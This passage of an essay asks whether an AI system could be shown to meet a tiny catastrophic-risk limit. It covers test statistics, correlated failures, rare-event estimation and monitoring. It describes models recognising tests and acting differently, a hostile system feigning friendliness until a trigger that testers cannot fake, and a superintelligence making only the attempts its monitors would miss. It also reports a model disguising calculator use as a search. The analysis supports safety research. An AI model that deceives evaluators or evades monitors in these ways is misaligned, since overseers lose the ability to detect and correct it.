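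The argument is convincing for the researchers' median but less reassuring for limits on acceptable risk, where the proposed numbers are tiny. These surveys asked for forecasts, and a person's forecast can change without changing how much risk they would accept. But setting a limit also means putting a small probability into figures, so the form of the answer could easily matter as much. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers such as 1 per cent. A question that began with the odds of being struck by lightning and asked for "1 in X" might bring answers much closer to Russell's.

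A pollster could try to cancel some of these effects by showing people the same limit over several periods. In the flood experiments, some players saw both the 1 per cent yearly chance and the 26 per cent chance over thirty years. They bought insurance about 2 percentage points less often than players who saw only the thirty-year figure and 3 points more often than those who saw only the yearly one, so they did not simply go by the larger number. The researchers regarded gaps that small as provisional.

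## Whether any system could be shown to meet the limit

Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance per day of killing everyone. Somebody then has to show that a real system meets it. Testers could run the system somewhere safe and count the days on which nothing goes wrong, but they would need an enormous number of days to rule out a failure this rare. They can't count extinctions, so they would have to count attempts to cause one, or smaller harms that stand in for it. In the experiments below, "failure" mostly means those smaller harms, such as a dangerous answer from a chatbot.

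### The rule of three

By the formula for cumulative risk, a system with a daily chance $p$ of failing has a chance of about $e^{-pn}$ of running for $n$ days without a failure. When $pn$ is 3, that chance is about 5 per cent, and a higher $p$ makes it lower. So if a system has run for $n$ days without failing, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its daily chance of failure is no higher than about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

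By this rule, ten years without a failure excludes only daily chances of failure above about one in 1,200. A system at that level would have a 95 per cent chance of failing in the next ten years.

| Daily limit | Quiet days needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 3 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 8,200 years | 300 days |
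| One in a billion | 3 billion | 8.2 million years | 820 years |
| Russell's looser limit for extinction | 110 billion | 300 million years | 30,000 years |

A system that only just met the limit, with a one in a million daily chance of failure, would probably not pass, because it would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through three million days without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a daily chance of failure of about one in 28 million. If it fails once and the testers carry on, they need about 4.7 million days in total to support the same limit.

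A large AI company could easily run 10,000 copies for 300 days. But the shortcut works only if the copies fail independently and the tests resemble real use.

### Copies that share their flaws

Copies of one model share its flaws, so in the worst case they would all fail on the same day. Then 10,000 copies running for 300 days without a failure provide 300 days of evidence, not three million. By the rule of three, this shows only that the daily chance of failure is below about 1 per cent, a bound 10,000 times the limit.

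Some failures of today's language models vary from copy to copy, because the models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 313 harmful requests on five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Testing many copies, each answering once, would reveal failures of this sort.

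The wording of a request mattered far more than chance, though. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst one. Every copy of a model has the same odds for a given wording, so testing ten thousand copies on the safe wording would not show how they respond to the dangerous one. Varying the situations in a test therefore matters more than adding copies.

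### Systems that recognise a test

The other condition is that the system behaves in tests as it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 openly available models, calls this the silent assumption behind safety benchmarks, and the assumption is getting harder to defend.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether records of an AI at work came from tests (413 records) or ordinary use (333). Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like 76 per cent of the time and the strongest 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

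Those records included a good deal of realistic material, whereas ordinary safety tests are much easier to spot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records in each group of standard tests, but also mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

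Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test, not whether they act differently in one. A model that spots a test might behave better than usual because people are watching, or worse because it treats the test as a simulation without consequences. Either would make the count of days without a failure misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

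A superintelligence would presumably recognise nearly every test that people could devise. If its aims were bad, testers would then see three million days without a failure whatever it planned to do later, which is the treacherous turn again.

Even a small doubt of this kind can outweigh the test results. Suppose the developers complete their three million days of testing, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that the system recognised the tests and has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day outside them. That possibility adds ten in a million to the risk on the first day, bringing the total to about eleven in a million, rather than the one in a million that the tests appeared to support.

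### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general version of this point during the debate about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the chance of disaster if the report's own argument is sound. The real risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound,

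$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Their example is an argument that looks very solid and puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Flaws therefore contribute a risk of one in a million, so the real risk is just over that, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument, not a one-in-a-billion accident.

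The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even with a patient's life at stake. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

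When the stated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the total up, because almost any other figure is higher. For a moderate risk, doubt could as easily lower the figure as raise it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an extreme case from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford about collider safety. Suppose his argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument left only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The risk would still be $10^{-18}$, which is ten thousand billion billion times higher than $10^{-40}$.

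For a superintelligence, the most important part of the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A collider would probably be harmless even if its safety report contained a mistake, but a superintelligence might be actively dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in ten, and the chance of a flaw is still one in 1,000, the total risk is at least one in 10,000, whatever the argument concluded. To meet Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million a year with the same chance of a flaw, developers would need to show that a system with a flawed safety argument had at most a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone.

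Like the danger in Ben's estimate, this risk is capped. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, the flaw can never add more than one in 1,000 to the total risk, however long the system runs.

Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second argument that the risk is low, one that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and in their example the total risk falls to about two in a billion. For an AI, one argument might come from tests of its behaviour and the other from an analysis of its internal workings. They would have to be independent, though. If both assume the system isn't hiding anything, they could fail together.

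### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

If waiting for failures takes too long, researchers need a way to estimate their probability without seeing them. Random testing can't do this for very rare failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of size $n$ almost always contains no instances of an event whose chance is far below one in $n$, so the result is the same whether the chance is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

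The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI that helps engineers and must never suggest building a doomsday device. Developers usually look for dangerous inputs and train the AI not to react to them, but this does nothing about inputs they fail to find. The researchers want to work out the probability from the AI's internal structure instead. Suppose a catastrophic suggestion requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active in one case in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$.

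That is the number Mangano mentioned, and it is just as fragile, because the chance would be one in 100 if the 20 features always occurred together. The researchers give a similar example, in which a simple network compares a number with an exact copy of itself and so always outputs a match. An estimate made one layer at a time does not account for the two numbers having the same source, so it puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent.

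They hope to catch a hostile system that is pretending to be friendly. Such a system may behave perfectly in every test, but it must occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. These mistakes could be too rare for testers to see and still make catastrophic behaviour far more likely than in a friendly system, so even a rough estimate of that likelihood might tell the two apart. The researchers also describe how the method could fail. A hostile system might wait for an event that testers can't fake, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. The method also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions. A weaker AI would probably have to provide it, and a much cleverer system might know exactly which actions the detector would miss.

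Wu and Hilton tried out the idea on very small language models, estimating the probability that a model would produce one particular word, or piece of a word, in response to random input. They chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one example of most targets.

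The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which means choosing inputs that make the rare word more likely and then correcting the count for that choice. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, an approach closer to what the Alignment Research Center hopes for, came second, and the better of them clearly beat random testing. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and testers can't do that when the failure is well hidden. The setting was also very artificial, with meaningless inputs and one-word outputs. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviour people worry about would involve long chains of actions in the outside world.

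Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion chance, for example, is the same as nine steps in a row with a one-in-ten chance each. The best method depended on how they scored errors. When they penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, their method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates heavily, an older method could do best because it tended to guess too high. For extinction the heavy penalty is surely the right one, so the most accurate method on average may not be the one to use.

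Angell and colleagues have worked with full-sized models and more realistic failures. They build a deliberately unsafe twin of a model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful answers from the twin, and then correct for how much more likely the twin was to give them than the original. The method matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers were enough to measure a chance of about one in 10,000. It requires full access to the model and another AI to judge which answers are harmful.

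Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten test prompts most likely to cause a failure and use it to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to cause one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use.

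Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, address that assumption. They take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, delete the last reply and have the new model write it instead. The new model mistakes these conversations for tests about as rarely as it does real ones. Across about 1.3 million conversations and several releases, most of their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

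A 21-fold error may be tolerable for a nuisance that happens a few times in 100,000 conversations, but for a limit on extinction it would mean a daily chance of one in 48,000 instead of one in a million. Williams and colleagues also warn that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula for cumulative risk, the chance of such a failure appearing is about 10 per cent.

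*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies methods from statistical physics to the same problem. Scale is the difficulty for all these methods. The rarest events Wu and Hilton measured had a one-in-a-billion chance per input, and they could check their estimates only because they could run billions of trials. Nobody could check an estimate that way at $10^{-15}$ per decision, the level a system making a billion decisions a day would need.

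### How many nines

Some people think even a one-in-a-million chance of failure is too high, because people will depend on AI more than on any earlier technology. Ireland's poor came to live on potatoes because potatoes worked so well, and many starved when the crop failed in the 1840s. If AI systems ran medicine, electricity, banking and the design of the next AI, a flaw in one could spread to all of them, and people might no longer know how to manage without them.

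*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a LessWrong post, argues that people are extremely reliable when a mistake would be fatal. This counters the common answer that the alternative to AI is people, who make mistakes all the time. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. Similar estimates are about one in a billion for airline pilots and about one in 60 million for cosmetic surgeons.

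These figures depend heavily on what counts as a decision. If a driver makes 1,000 decisions a mile, the same number of deaths gives a failure rate of one in 100 billion decisions, and the driver seems ten times more reliable without driving any better. A daily limit avoids this problem because counting more decisions in a day doesn't change the daily chance of failure.

Commenters on the post objected more convincingly that most of a driver's wrong decisions do no harm because the driver corrects them a moment later. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes and have time to notice and fix it. Another pointed out that surgery used to be far deadlier, and that better tools and training, rather than better people, made it safer. The extra nines of reliability seem to come from the whole system, including roads, checklists and chances to correct mistakes, and an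 AI could have its own version of that system.

An AI with bad aims is more like a pilot who crashes on purpose than one who makes a mistake. When another commenter brought this up, alyssavance cited a count of eight such crashes on commercial flights in fifty years, out of roughly a billion flights, or about one in 125 million. That low rate depends on human pilots wanting to live and on a second person in the cockpit.

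Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, spent six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he explains that such engineers know exactly what the device must do and what conditions it will meet, and have a detailed model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts. They test the device more to compare measurements with the model than to see whether it passes, because a mismatch reveals something they had not understood. That is how the sensor could work on its first trip, which nobody could rehearse.

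Byrnes thinks that an AI capable of inventing and running new companies fails the first of these conditions. Nobody in 1994 could have written instructions for every decision Jeff Bezos would make at Amazon, because the cloud computing business did not exist. Such an AI would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Yet he thinks AGI requires at least this kind of engineering, because the first time such systems have a real chance to seize power, they have to behave well without a rehearsal. He concludes that people need the same depth of understanding of an AI's motives and are nowhere near having it.

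The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful about written rules. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* he argues for detailed specifications that an AI follows as professionals follow a code of conduct. He suggests that developers might reach any number of nines by spending more resources on compliance, though he says nobody knows how to do this yet. Byrnes replies to such proposals that a clever AI obeying the letter of a long list of rules will find loopholes, while one that obeys their spirit needs only the rule "Don't do bad things." One of his commenters pointed out that today's models do follow long specifications fairly well. The dispute is therefore about whether that success will carry over to systems working on problems that nobody imagined when writing the rules.

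Byrnes doubts that any system could be shown to meet the limit. He gives the example of a car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might be 10 per cent reliable, or not reliable at all, in cold rain at high speed. Engineers can add nines of reliability by testing and fixing under conditions they can reproduce, but they can predict what will happen in the rain only if they understand how the car works. One commenter, who had built large computer systems, said he could turn two nines into four or five by combining unreliable parts, and that a data centre full of AIs would allow the same approach. Another with similar experience warned that after about three nines, each further one takes far more effort than the last. Barak notes that aviation took fifty years to cut deaths per kilometre about a hundredfold, and doubts that AI developers will have that long.

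### Catching failures before they are final

Barak also suggests worrying less about preventing every failure and more about noticing failures. He quotes a former colleague's remark that houses avoid burglary because of their alarms, not their locks. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every attempt.

Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of attempting something terrible, and monitors stop 99 per cent of attempts. The chance of a disaster is then one in a million per day. This meets the limit, even though the system is a hundred times as likely to attempt something terrible as the limit would allow without monitors.

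It is also much easier to test. By the rule of three, supporting a daily chance of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 quiet days, which 10,000 independent copies can complete in three days. Showing that the monitors miss at most 1 per cent of attempts takes about 300 staged attempts, all of them caught. Together these tests replace three million quiet days, though with somewhat lower confidence because either result could be a fluke.

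A caught attempt is also valuable evidence. If the owners switch the system off for good the first time the monitors stop it, the total risk can never exceed the 1 per cent chance that the first attempt succeeds, however long the system runs. If they repair and restart it after each caught attempt, the risk keeps accumulating unless the repairs work.

All this assumes that the monitors do as well against real attempts as against staged ones. But a hostile superintelligence, unlike a broken machine, could choose when to act. If it can work out which 1 per cent of attempts the monitors would miss, it will make only those, and the catch rate falls from 99 per cent to zero. It may also recognise the staged attempts as tests. Detection therefore helps most with accidents and with systems not much cleverer than their monitors.

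Barak goes further and argues that humanity could survive even a superintelligence with bad aims. He thinks the outcome depends on how powerful it is compared with everything else. With its current arsenal, North Korea might have conquered the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. If well-behaved superintelligences commanded most of the world's computing power, they could contain a bad one, and humanity could recover from its failure.

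He accepts that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. His argument also depends on the defenders staying well behaved when the attacker does not. If most of them were copies of the same model, a flaw that turned one against people might turn the others at the same time.
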